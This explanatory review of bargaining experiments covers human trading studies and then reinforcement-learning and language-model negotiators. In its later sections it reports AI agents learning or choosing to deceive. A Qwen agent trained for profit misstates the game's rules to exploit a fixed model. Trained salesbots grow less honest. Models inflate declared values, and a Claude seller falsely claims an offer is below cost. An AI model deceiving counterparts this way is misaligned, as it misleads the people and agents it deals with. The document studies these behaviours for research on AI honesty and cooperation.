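In the experiment, participants bargained over three items by exchanging offers, with no chat. Buyers' values and sellers' costs were whole numbers between 0 and 33. Theory predicts that private information will mainly prevent trade in items with a small gain from trade (8 or less). Participants traded these items at the following rates.

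| What participants knew | Share of small-gain items traded |
|---|---|
| Only their own values or costs | 57% |
| Also the total gain, with separate offers for each item | 54% |
| Also the total gain, with offers for bundles | 72% |
| Everything | 81% |

Knowing the total therefore helped only when participants could make offers for bundles, as the theorem predicts. The improvement came entirely from negotiations in which more than one item was worth trading. The remaining gap between 72 and 81 percent was not statistically significant. Jackson and co-authors ran their own experiment on communication and the number of items and, according to Bochet and colleagues, also showed that for some distributions of values the two sides learn the total gain while bargaining. Having many items helps because high and low values then tend to average out, as they do under a claim quota.

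Better information didn't make bargaining more efficient overall. It helped for items with small gains, but when the gains were large, participants who knew more about each other took more risks and disagreed more about what was fair, which offset the improvement. People who chose riskier lotteries after the experiment, or who kept more than half in a separate division task, reached fewer agreements. Bochet and colleagues compare this with Larsen's estimate that buyers and sellers of wholesale used cars missed 12 to 23 percent of the possible gains, even though private information alone should have caused very little loss.

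Although participants could make offers at any time, most pairs took turns, and those who did were more likely to reach an efficient agreement. Many concessions split the difference between the two latest demands. This helped pairs agree, but it rewards people who begin with an extreme demand. Participants made more aggressive demands for bundles than for single items, which the theory doesn't predict.

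Disagreements about fairness also matter when two people divide ten coins. Camerer and colleagues describe experiments by Alvin Roth and others in which people divided points that were worth different amounts of money to each player. Between 10 and 20 percent of these negotiations failed, although theory predicts no failures. In many of them, one player wanted to divide the points equally and the other wanted to divide the money equally, each favoring the division that was better for them.

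In the coin game, dividing the ten coins equally gives a high-value player 50 and a low-value player 5. Dividing the money equally gives each player 9.09, but the low-value player then gets 9.09 of the ten coins. If the players expected to divide the money equally, a player who claimed a high value would get fewer coins. A high-value player facing an honest low-value rival would do better to claim a value of 1, get five coins and earn 50 instead of 9.09. Fair-minded people could therefore lead each other to understate how much they value the coins instead of exaggerating it.

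### Shading when honesty pays

People sometimes misstate their values even when it costs them money. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, used a double auction with a bonus large enough to make honesty the best strategy. If the two parties trade, the buyer in effect pays the seller's ask, the seller receives the buyer's bid, and the experimenter makes up the difference. For example, a buyer who values the good at 80 and faces an ask of 60 earns 20 whether he bids 60, 70 or 80. Bidding less never lowers the price he pays, and if he bids below the ask, say 55, he loses the deal and earns nothing.

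In an earlier experiment, Parco and Rapoport described the trading profit and the bonus separately, and participants may not have noticed what the two added up to. Parco and Murphy therefore gave their 40 participants a much simpler explanation. The instructions didn't mention a bonus, and they told players explicitly that their own offer affected whether a trade took place but not what they earned from it.

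The clearer instructions raised the share of worthwhile trades that pairs completed from 80 to 89 percent. But even with the bonus and the clearer instructions, only 31 percent of buyers' bids and 22 percent of sellers' asks were truthful, compared with 10 and 3 percent without any bonus. More than 40 percent of offers on each side still differed from the truth by more than five units in the direction that would normally bring a better price. Participants became more honest over the 50 rounds but did not become fully honest.

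Confusion explains part of this, since a change of wording alone made people more honest. The rest looks more like a habit from ordinary bargaining, where offering less than the full value usually makes sense. People may still dislike lying. A buyer who bids 70 for something worth 80 to him hasn't made a false statement, and some people in Possajennikov and Saran's experiment became more honest when the experimenters asked for their value instead of a price.

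In *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, a later version of their study, Possajennikov and Saran (2023) tried to explain their participants' offers with several models. The best one fits better than equilibrium models or a model based on fairness. It assumes that people begin by treating the other side's offers as random, then gradually move towards what would have worked in earlier rounds, and may also dislike departing from their true value. However, the participants made these offers without talking, and the model does little to explain why people who meet face to face so often tell each other the truth and keep to the price they agreed.

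## Bargaining agents trained by reinforcement learning

Software agents can learn to bargain much as Possajennikov and Saran's model assumes people do, by shifting towards actions that have worked before. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought more reward than expected. A program whose reward is its own payoff comes to behave like a selfish player without calculating an equilibrium. Many bargaining games have both honest and babbling equilibria, and experiments can show which ones these agents reach.

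### A short history

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner by chatting in English. Each side knew only what the items were worth to itself. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and were then trained by reinforcement learning. Some also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible remark.

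Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent asked for items that were worthless to it and later gave them up as a concession. In one negotiation, only the two hats had any value for the agent. It first asked for the hats and four worthless books, then offered to settle for the hats alone, which earned it the highest possible score. The recruit who pretends to prefer September uses the same tactic, but nobody had programmed it into these agents. Against people, the strongest agents averaged 4.6 points to their partners' 4.2. But only 57 percent of these negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 80 percent between two people, because many people preferred getting nothing to giving in.

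In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents to divide three kinds of item. The agents could send each other non-binding strings of symbols that had no meaning at first. Selfish agents captured 75 percent of the highest possible joint reward with these messages and 77 percent with no communication. With messages, they mostly repeated a single symbol, and a classifier that read the messages predicted their values barely better than chance. When Cao and colleagues rewarded both agents for the joint total instead, one agent learned to describe its values and the other to work out the division, and together they captured 99 percent.

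Cao and colleagues took this as support for Sobel and Crawford's theory, which they read as ruling out communication once interests diverge. But the theory allows some communication in that case, and selfish players can honestly rank several goods, so selfishness alone may not explain why the agents failed to communicate. Agents that begin with meaningless symbols also have no shared language to help them move beyond babbling. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated play would help, because their agents had no memory of earlier games and couldn't punish a lie.

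*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) describes a game between a sender and a receiver whose interests overlap to varying degrees. Agents trained by standard methods communicated more when their interests overlapped more, and still communicated when they were partly in competition. In the negotiation game that Cao and colleagues had used, changing the rule for ending a negotiation was enough to get selfish agents to communicate.

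### A hand whose value depends on the rival's

Piche and colleagues studied the same question with language models, which can state a value in words before any training. Their game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round, two players receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand, or upper hand, values each of ten coins at 10, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and they alternate who speaks first each round. Both then propose how many coins to keep, without seeing the other's proposal, and the proportional rule sets the shares. Before the next round, both players see both hands and both proposals.

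A player holding rock doesn't know what the coins are worth until it learns whether the rival holds paper or scissors, so values are interdependent. The coins are always worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player therefore averages 27.5 under greedy play, as in the private-value game, but giving every coin to the player with the upper hand raises that average to 50. Honest talk could add 22.5 per player, twice as much as when both players can draw the same value.

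Suppose each player privately reports a hand to a mediator, who gives all ten coins to the player whose reported hand wins and splits them evenly if the reports match. If the other player is honest, a player holding rock can expect the following payoffs.

| Reported hand | Rival holds paper, so coins are worth 1 | Rival holds scissors, so coins are worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (the truth) | 0 | 100 | 50 |
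| Scissors | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Paper | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Honesty is by far the best choice. A player who falsely reports scissors gets an average of 7.5 coins instead of 5, but many of them arrive when they are worth only 1. This is why the equal-shares proof doesn't apply here.

The result depends on both players reporting before they learn the other's hand, just as the car buyer had to state his favourite colour before seeing the car. Suppose the first player openly says "rock" and the second holds scissors. The second player now knows that the coins are worth 1 each to it and that an honest report will get it none of them. If it claims paper instead, it gets all ten, a gain of 10. The second player is then in the same position as a player with a private value, so the equal-shares proof applies again. If the first player is honest, no rule for dividing the coins can then raise the average joint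 payoff above 55.

Trust-and-Split has no mediator in any case, so two selfish players who meet once will both be greedy, as in the private-value game.

Endless repetition makes honesty possible. Suppose both players follow the honest rule from the private-value game, stating their hands instead of their values, and any breach brings permanent greedy play. The most tempting breach is the second speaker's lie, which gains 10. An honest statement followed by a greedy request gains only 5, and a first speaker who lies can expect to lose in the same round, for the reasons shown in the table. Honesty therefore holds if

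22.5 · δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 10

which requires δ to be at least 10/32.5, or about 0.31. The threshold is the same as in the private-value game because the gain from cheating and the value of cooperation have both doubled.

### Training for one's own payoff

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own payoffs while playing against themselves. All of them ended in greedy play, averaging 27.5, though some Qwen models did better for a while before returning to it. The trained agents stated their hands truthfully but asked for every coin, so their messages were not influential.

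The agents are honest, probably because lying to a greedy listener earns them nothing extra, so the rewards don't push their messages away from what the model would have said before training.

Impatience can't explain the greedy requests, because each round in training counted for 0.96 as much as the one before, and honesty requires only 0.31. Piche and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether the number of rounds was fixed or random. But greedy play is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and an agent that treats its partner as part of a fixed environment can't account for the possibility that asking for less might change the partner's behaviour.

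Piche and colleagues also trained agents on a game without messages, in which two players divide hats, books and balls and can see each other's values. These agents learned to ask for every item too, averaging 82.5 when about 128 was possible, so the opportunity to lie does not explain this behavior either.

Language models can easily learn the efficient plan if their reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 when they played one another in Trust-and-Split. Cao and colleagues' agents had also succeeded when they shared a reward. But against greedy agents, the agents trained on the summed reward averaged 17.5, while their opponents averaged 50.6. An agent that always asked for ten coins with the upper hand and none with the lower would have averaged 25, so these agents must sometimes have asked for too little even when the coins were worth 10 to them.

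### Advantage Alignment

The alternative is to train an agent to take account of how its rival learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) applied this idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners learned to defect regardless of earlier moves, while most of the new agents learned *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the rival's last move. But the method is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters in the agent.

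Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper method. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better a player does from that round onwards than expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · (γ · Aₜ₋₁ + γ² · Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in round t, and Bₜ is the rival's. The sum in brackets is the agent's record in earlier rounds, with recent rounds weighted most because the discount factor γ is below 1. β sets the strength of the added term, and when β is zero, only ordinary training remains.

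The added term multiplies the agent's past record by the action's current effect on the rival, so whether it encourages or discourages the action depends on the signs of both factors.

| | Action is good for the rival | Action is bad for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has done better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Agent has done worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

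For example, suppose an agent with the lower hand steps aside for a greedy rival. This costs the agent 5 and brings the rival 50. Piche and colleagues divide payoffs by 100, so if we count only this round, Aₜ is −0.05 and Bₜ is 0.5. Ordinary training would make stepping aside less likely. With their settings of β = 2 and γ = 0.96, and an advantage of 0.2 in the only earlier round, the total becomes

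−0.05 + 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × (0.96 × 0.2) = 0.13

and stepping aside becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage had been −0.2, the total would be −0.23 and the agent would learn to hold on to its coins.

Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the rival learns to maximize its own payoff and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain. An agent can then encourage a rival's helpful action by raising the rival's payoff from it. If the rival steps aside in round 3 and the agent returns the favour in round 4, the rival gains from having stepped aside. The product of the agent's advantage in round 3 and the rival's in round 4 measures how useful that incentive is to the agent. The method therefore gives no weight to the rival's welfare for its own sake.

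Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term has no effect once both agents are playing an equilibrium. The method may therefore keep agents from settling into permanent greedy play, but it can't stop such play once they have settled into it.

### What the trained agents did

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times with Advantage Alignment. The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

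| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | Joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The average of 41.6 combines two different outcomes. In six of the eight runs, the agents learned to ask for close to ten coins when they had the upper hand and close to none when they had the lower. In the other two, they became greedy. If those two runs earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46, more than four fifths of the possible gain.

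Greedy opponents could take little from these agents. An agent that cooperated in the first round and was greedy in the other nine would average about 27.3 and limit a greedy rival to 30, close to the actual result. But the agents weren't especially fair, since they took more from the joint-reward agents than they gave back.

In one game that Piche and colleagues describe, a rival with the lower hand asked for too many coins. The agent responded greedily, then returned to cooperating after the rival did. This punishment is milder than permanent greedy play, but it can be enough to deter cheating. A rival that cheats once gains at most 10 and, if it then cooperates while the agent punishes it, loses an average of 25 in the next round, so honesty is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.40.

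Piche and colleagues trained new agents to maximize only their own payoffs against fixed agents from the Advantage Alignment runs, and the new agents learned to cooperate. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in either game about dividing items.

The training had two other components besides the added term. In half of their practice games, agents played against earlier versions of themselves instead of the latest one. The training procedure also grouped games that began from the same random seed and judged each game against the others in its group, so an agent got no credit for favorable starting conditions. Piche and colleagues removed each component in turn and ran each variant three times.

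| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Items with public values | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play, for comparison | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Training against earlier versions of the agent made a large difference when values were public, but none in Trust-and-Split. Comparison within groups mattered most in Trust-and-Split, probably because without it, luck with the hands hides the effect of what an agent says and asks for.

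### Learning to mislead a fixed listener

An agent gains nothing by lying to a greedy partner that learns alongside it, but a partner that never learns is easier to deceive. Piche and colleagues used ordinary training for a Qwen agent that bargained with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to earn more than GPT-OSS-120B, whose payoff fell.

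The agent had learned to misstate which hand wins. For example, when GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the agent held scissors, the agent would say that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the conversation that Piche and colleagues reproduce, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its opponent was deceiving it. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the learning agent learned the same tactic after about 150 steps.

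The theory of cheap talk doesn't cover this kind of lie. The agent told the truth about its hand, which was private information, and lied about a rule that both players could check. In an equilibrium, every player knows the rules and would ignore such a claim. Both deceived models were running with low reasoning effort, so a model that reasoned longer might not have believed the lie.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that training for profit also reduces honesty in trade. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and simultaneous price offers until a bid met an ask or time ran out. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B in one role while an untrained copy played the other. When the trained side knew both values, trained buyers lowered the price by about 45 percent of the available gain, and trained sellers raised it by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the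 training method. Another language model rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and its ratings fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. With one method of training sellers, buyers paid more on average than the good was worth to them.

Without messages, the trained buyers' effect on the price fell from 22 percent of the gain to 1 percent. Trained sellers relied more on aggressive offers, but when they couldn't send messages, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63 percent to 2.5 percent.

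Even when both roles were trained together, sellers became less honest, pairs made fewer deals, and the total gain from trade fell by as much as 14 percentage points. A buyer and seller who both demand too much get nothing, whereas greedy agents in Trust-and-Split still divide all the coins.

Two other projects trained one side to negotiate against counterparts with private price limits. According to *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), untrained agents often gave in within a few turns, revealed their own limits or exceeded their budgets. A buyer rewarded for its economic gain passed through four phases of strategy and became a tough negotiator. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller that tended to fixate on the highest current bid before training. It learned to set high initial prices and to probe several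 buyers for the one willing to pay most, and it earned more than leading general-purpose models did in the same role. In both projects, the agents learned to discover the other side's limits for their own benefit, and neither project trained agents to reveal information honestly to each other.

### Conditions for cooperation

Among language models, Advantage Alignment has so far produced cooperation only in the Qwen-2.5 family. Piche and colleagues also tried it on the similarly sized Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split, but all three runs failed after about 400 training steps, and the model's output became malformed. They used the same settings as for Qwen, so different settings might have helped.

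Even with Qwen, β has to be chosen carefully. Agents become greedy if it is too small, and if it is too large, the added term can overwhelm their interest in their own payoff. An agent can then increase the term by doing badly itself, because its poor record and the harm to its rival both count as negative, and their product is positive. Piche and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2, and needed 2 for Trust-and-Split. They attribute the failed runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those used to update it, which made the agents' language deteriorate.

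The method also requires access to the rival's advantages during training, although the trained agent sees only its own hand and the public record. Duque and colleagues made all values public in their own negotiation game because this access would otherwise have given their agents an unfair edge over ordinary learners. In Trust-and-Split, the players reveal enough after each round that either can calculate the other's payoff. If values were never revealed, two organizations that trained their agents separately would have to share private information or estimate it.

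Backward induction predicts greedy play in a game that always lasts ten rounds. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment can avoid this because the method rewards them for returning favours even in the last round, when the rival can no longer reciprocate. A selfish opponent with the lower hand in the last round could exploit this, gaining 10 by lying when it speaks second and 5 by making a greedy request when it speaks first. It has the lower hand only half the time, so the average gain is 3.75 in a game in which each player can earn about 500. The newcomers that Piche and colleagues trained may not have learned to exploit such a small gain. More capable agents might, and could then start to cheat in earlier rounds as well.

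In games with more than two players, an agent must also decide whose favours to return. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula by adding up the other players' advantages and multiplying the total by how well the agent itself has done so far. An agent that has done badly then has a reason to harm all the other players, including those who treated it well.

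In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) question whether agents need a special formula. They argue that methods like Advantage Alignment make rigid assumptions about how the rival learns, and that these assumptions become inconsistent when the rival uses the same method. Their agents play 100-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen simple strategy. An agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

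An opponent can exploit an adaptive agent by rewarding it for cooperating more than its fair share. Weis and colleagues found that agents learn to do this to one another. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating. Agents that trained only against one another, or that knew from the start whom they were facing, defected instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore lead to cooperation if the training partners are varied enough. But the game had no private information and the agents couldn't send messages, so the experiment didn't test whether varied partners would also make agents honest.

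## What language models declare when their value is private

A language model can bargain without training for the game if its prompt gives it the rules, its private value and a goal. Its behaviour then depends on its general training and on how the prompt describes the task. Several experiments from 2026 show how honest such models are and whether their honesty affects the deal.

### Fines and the size of lies

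In Zaman and colleagues' experiment with fines for misstatements, pairs of agents divided 100 tokens by the proportional-claims rule. Each agent knew only its own value per token. The two talked for three rounds, then each declared a value, with no practical upper limit on the number. The discussion was cheap talk, but the declarations determined the shares, so an agent couldn't tell the truth and then ask for everything, as the trained agents in Trust-and-Split did.

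The experiment varied the fine (0, 80 or 250), the gap between the two true values, and the instructions. The values were close together, about ten times apart, or up to a hundred times apart. The models were told that they had to be honest, told to aim for an agreement, given no added instruction, told to maximize their payoff, or told that misstatement was a legitimate tactic. Each of six models played 20 games against a copy of itself under each of the 45 combinations, for a total of 5,400 games. A declaration counted as a lie if it exceeded the true value by more than 10 percent.

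The fine had the largest average effect on the rate of lying, at 0.250 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.112 for the instructions and 0.034 for the gap between the values. With a fine of 250, five of the six models almost never lied.

That is sensible if the rival is honest. Against an honest rival with value r, a player with value v who declared an enormous number instead of the truth would gain almost

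100vr / (v + r)

For the 15 pairs of values in the experiment, the gain from an enormous lie ranges from 67 to 231. A fine of 80 leaves such a lie profitable in 13 of the pairs, while a fine of 250 makes it unprofitable in all of them. But even the larger fine is enough only if the players expect each other to be honest. If a player with value 100 expects the rival to declare 100 as well, declaring 9,900 would bring 99 tokens instead of 50, a gain of 4,900.

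Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the six models that doesn't reason before answering, lied about as often with the largest fine as with none. It still had the lowest overall rate of lying, at 9.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 11.9 percent. At the other extreme, GPT-5.5 lied at least 80 percent of the time in 29 percent of the combinations.

Most lies were either small or very large. Only 1 percent of Llama's lies and 6 percent of Claude's exceeded the true value by more than 200, while the other four models' shares ranged from 76 to 100 percent. A fixed fine makes small lies a poor choice. A player with value 10 who declares 12 to an honest rival with value 3 gains only 31, but pays the same fine as one who declares a million. Llama told small lies whatever the fine, so it probably lost money on most of the lies that carried a fine.

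### Agreeing on a number

In one game that Zaman and colleagues reproduce, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 used the discussion to negotiate their declarations. The first valued each token at 1 and the second at 80, and there was no fine. The first called its value modest and pointed out that equal declarations would give each of them 50 tokens. It suggested that both declare 1, and later 10. The second refused both numbers because they would be untrue for it, and proposed that each declare its true value. It finally offered 80, its true value, and both declared 80.

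By then, the second agent had stated its value exactly, and the first had said that its own was below 10. But they used the conversation to agree on equal shares, much like the people who agreed on a price in face-to-face bargaining. The first agent's share was worth 50 to it, and the second's was worth 4,000. If both had declared their values honestly, the second would have received almost 99 tokens, and the joint payoff would have risen from 4,050 to about 7,900.

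The agreement wasn't self-enforcing, because the first agent could have taken 99 tokens by declaring 8,000. It kept its word and gave up almost half of them. The experiment still scores its declaration of 80 as a lie, even though the second agent had proposed the number and knew it was false. A rate of misstatement therefore includes some statements that deceive nobody. We can't tell from one conversation how common such agreements are.

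### Contracts with a second term

Honest talk has a better chance when the parties bargain over more than one thing. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts that specified an order size and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60.

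A high-demand buyer would like the seller to think its demand is low, because the seller would then expect less money. But to be convincing, the buyer would have to place a small order and miss profitable sales. A low-demand buyer would miss fewer such sales by ordering the same amount, and this difference can satisfy the sorting condition.

In the 2,160 main negotiations, nine models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible profit, ignoring the cost of delay. They averaged about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium.

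The messages often revealed the buyer's type. High-demand buyers disclosed or hinted at their type in 48 percent of their messages and posed as low-demand buyers in 4 percent. Low-demand buyers disclosed or hinted at theirs in 52 percent and posed as high-demand buyers in 1.4 percent. The remaining messages avoided the subject. A language model assigned these labels, so the figures are approximate. Opening offers also hinted at the buyer's type. Buyers who made the first offer asked for an average of 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low.

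To test whether words affected the deal, Liang and Xu repeated the negotiations with numerical offers only. The share of possible profit that the agents captured fell from 95.4 to 92.8 percent overall, and from 98.9 to 98.3 percent for each company's strongest model. Words had a larger effect on who got the profit, but the direction depended on the model. Without words, the buyer's share rose from 40 to 64 percent between two GPT-4o-mini agents and fell from 51 to 46 percent between two Gemini-3-Flash agents. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. Removing words also removes persuasion, so the comparison can't show how much honest disclosure contributed by itself.

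The buyers only partly followed the logic of the equilibrium. An impatient high-demand buyer has more reason to hide its type, because a seller who knows the buyer's type can extract more. Liang and Xu had a model classify the buyers' private reasoning together with their messages. Yet by this classification, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 9 percent of their turns when they were most impatient and 18 percent when both sides were patient.

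### Rankings and exact values

A designer can also give agents accurate information directly, so that they don't have to decide whom to believe. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much ten models should know about one another. In one setting, two agents traded two goods, and each held most of the good that the other preferred. Each agent knew its own values and was told either nothing about the other's values, how the other ranked the goods, or the other's exact values.

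In another setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without talking. They knew either the exact values and costs, or how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. The table gives the percentage of the possible gains that agents captured.

| Setting | Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade in two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
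| Trade in two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trade in two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

A ranking shows which way each good should move, and traders can credibly tell each other their rankings. Exact values also show how little the other side would accept. In the markets where the second agent had the most to gain from hard bargaining, GPT-6 Sol agents that knew exact values made 1.5 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain but reduced the total gain, compared with 0.63 when they knew only rankings. In the auctions, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so worthwhile trades failed.

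Claude Sonnet 5 proposed better trades when it knew the exact values. With ten goods instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models.

Conversation can partly replace knowledge of other agents' values. When agents knew only their own values, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains by 30.6 percentage points. When they also knew the others' exact values, the increase was only 2.8 points. But longer conversations also allowed more offers, so the agents may have learned as much from rejected proposals as from what they told each other. The test used only six markets.

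When agents bargained over a single good, knowing the exact values encouraged them to exploit their position. A buyer and a seller took turns sending up to six messages, and the sixth could only accept or reject an offer, so whoever spoke first made the final offer. When both knew the exact cost and value, Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7 percent of the gain if they spoke first and 17.4 percent if the buyer did.

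Erdogan and colleagues also describe a lie that may have ruined a deal. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6 that an offer of 25 was below cost. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller said that this was below cost too and ended the negotiation, so it gave up a profit of 3.6 and neither side gained anything.

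### Explaining mistakes and hiding betrayals

Agents may also hide their intentions. In Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, copies of the small model Gemma-3-12B played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance reversed one action in ten, so a player could defect by accident. After choosing an action, each agent could send its opponent a single sentence to read before the next round. The prompts made some agents neutral, some benevolent and some deceptive.

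The neutral and benevolent agents almost always kept their promises to cooperate, while the deceptive ones broke 84 percent of theirs. A message from an honest agent reduced uncertainty about the agent's next action by about half a bit, compared with only 0.02 bits for a message from a deceptive agent. One bit is the uncertainty in an even choice between two actions.

With honest messages, neutral agents returned to cooperation after a mutual defection 22 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent without messages, apparently because an honest partner could make its intentions clear. In the coin game, explaining intentions in a similar way might keep a false alarm from ending cooperation, as long as cheats couldn't give the same explanation.

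In a four-player game, each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste that would otherwise stop them growing. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, messages raised its payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 a round and lowered the others' payoffs from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others couldn't stop it from benefiting from their cleaning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had told it to deceive, so their experiment can't show how often the model would do so without that instruction.

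### Wording, partners and stakes

The exact wording of an instruction seems to matter less than its meaning. Zaman and colleagues reworded each of their five instructions twice, and the effect of the instructions on lying was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in the three versions. But they tested this with only one combination of fine and value gap.

A model's results against itself can differ widely from its results against other models. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a Qwen3-Max buyer took 91 percent of the profit from a Qwen3-Max seller, but 59 percent from GPT-5.2 and 61 percent from Gemini-3-Pro. Some findings also hold for mixed pairs. Erdogan and colleagues tested six pairings of four models, and all six captured less in the auctions with exact values than in those with rankings.

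A model that is honest about its private value may not be honest in other tasks. Zaman and colleagues also tested their six models in a debate, a shared-resource game, a sale and a committee decision. A model's rank for manipulation in one task barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055.

Results for particular models quickly become outdated. The older, weaker models in Liang and Xu's main negotiations accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of their deals, while the strongest models never did. It can also be unclear which model a result describes. Zaman and colleagues call two models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but list the technical names of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for them.

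The payoffs in all these experiments were only numbers in a prompt, and Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether the models recognized that they were in a test. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded real goods for about seventy people and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Misstated values are much harder to detect in such a market because no experimenter assigned the values.
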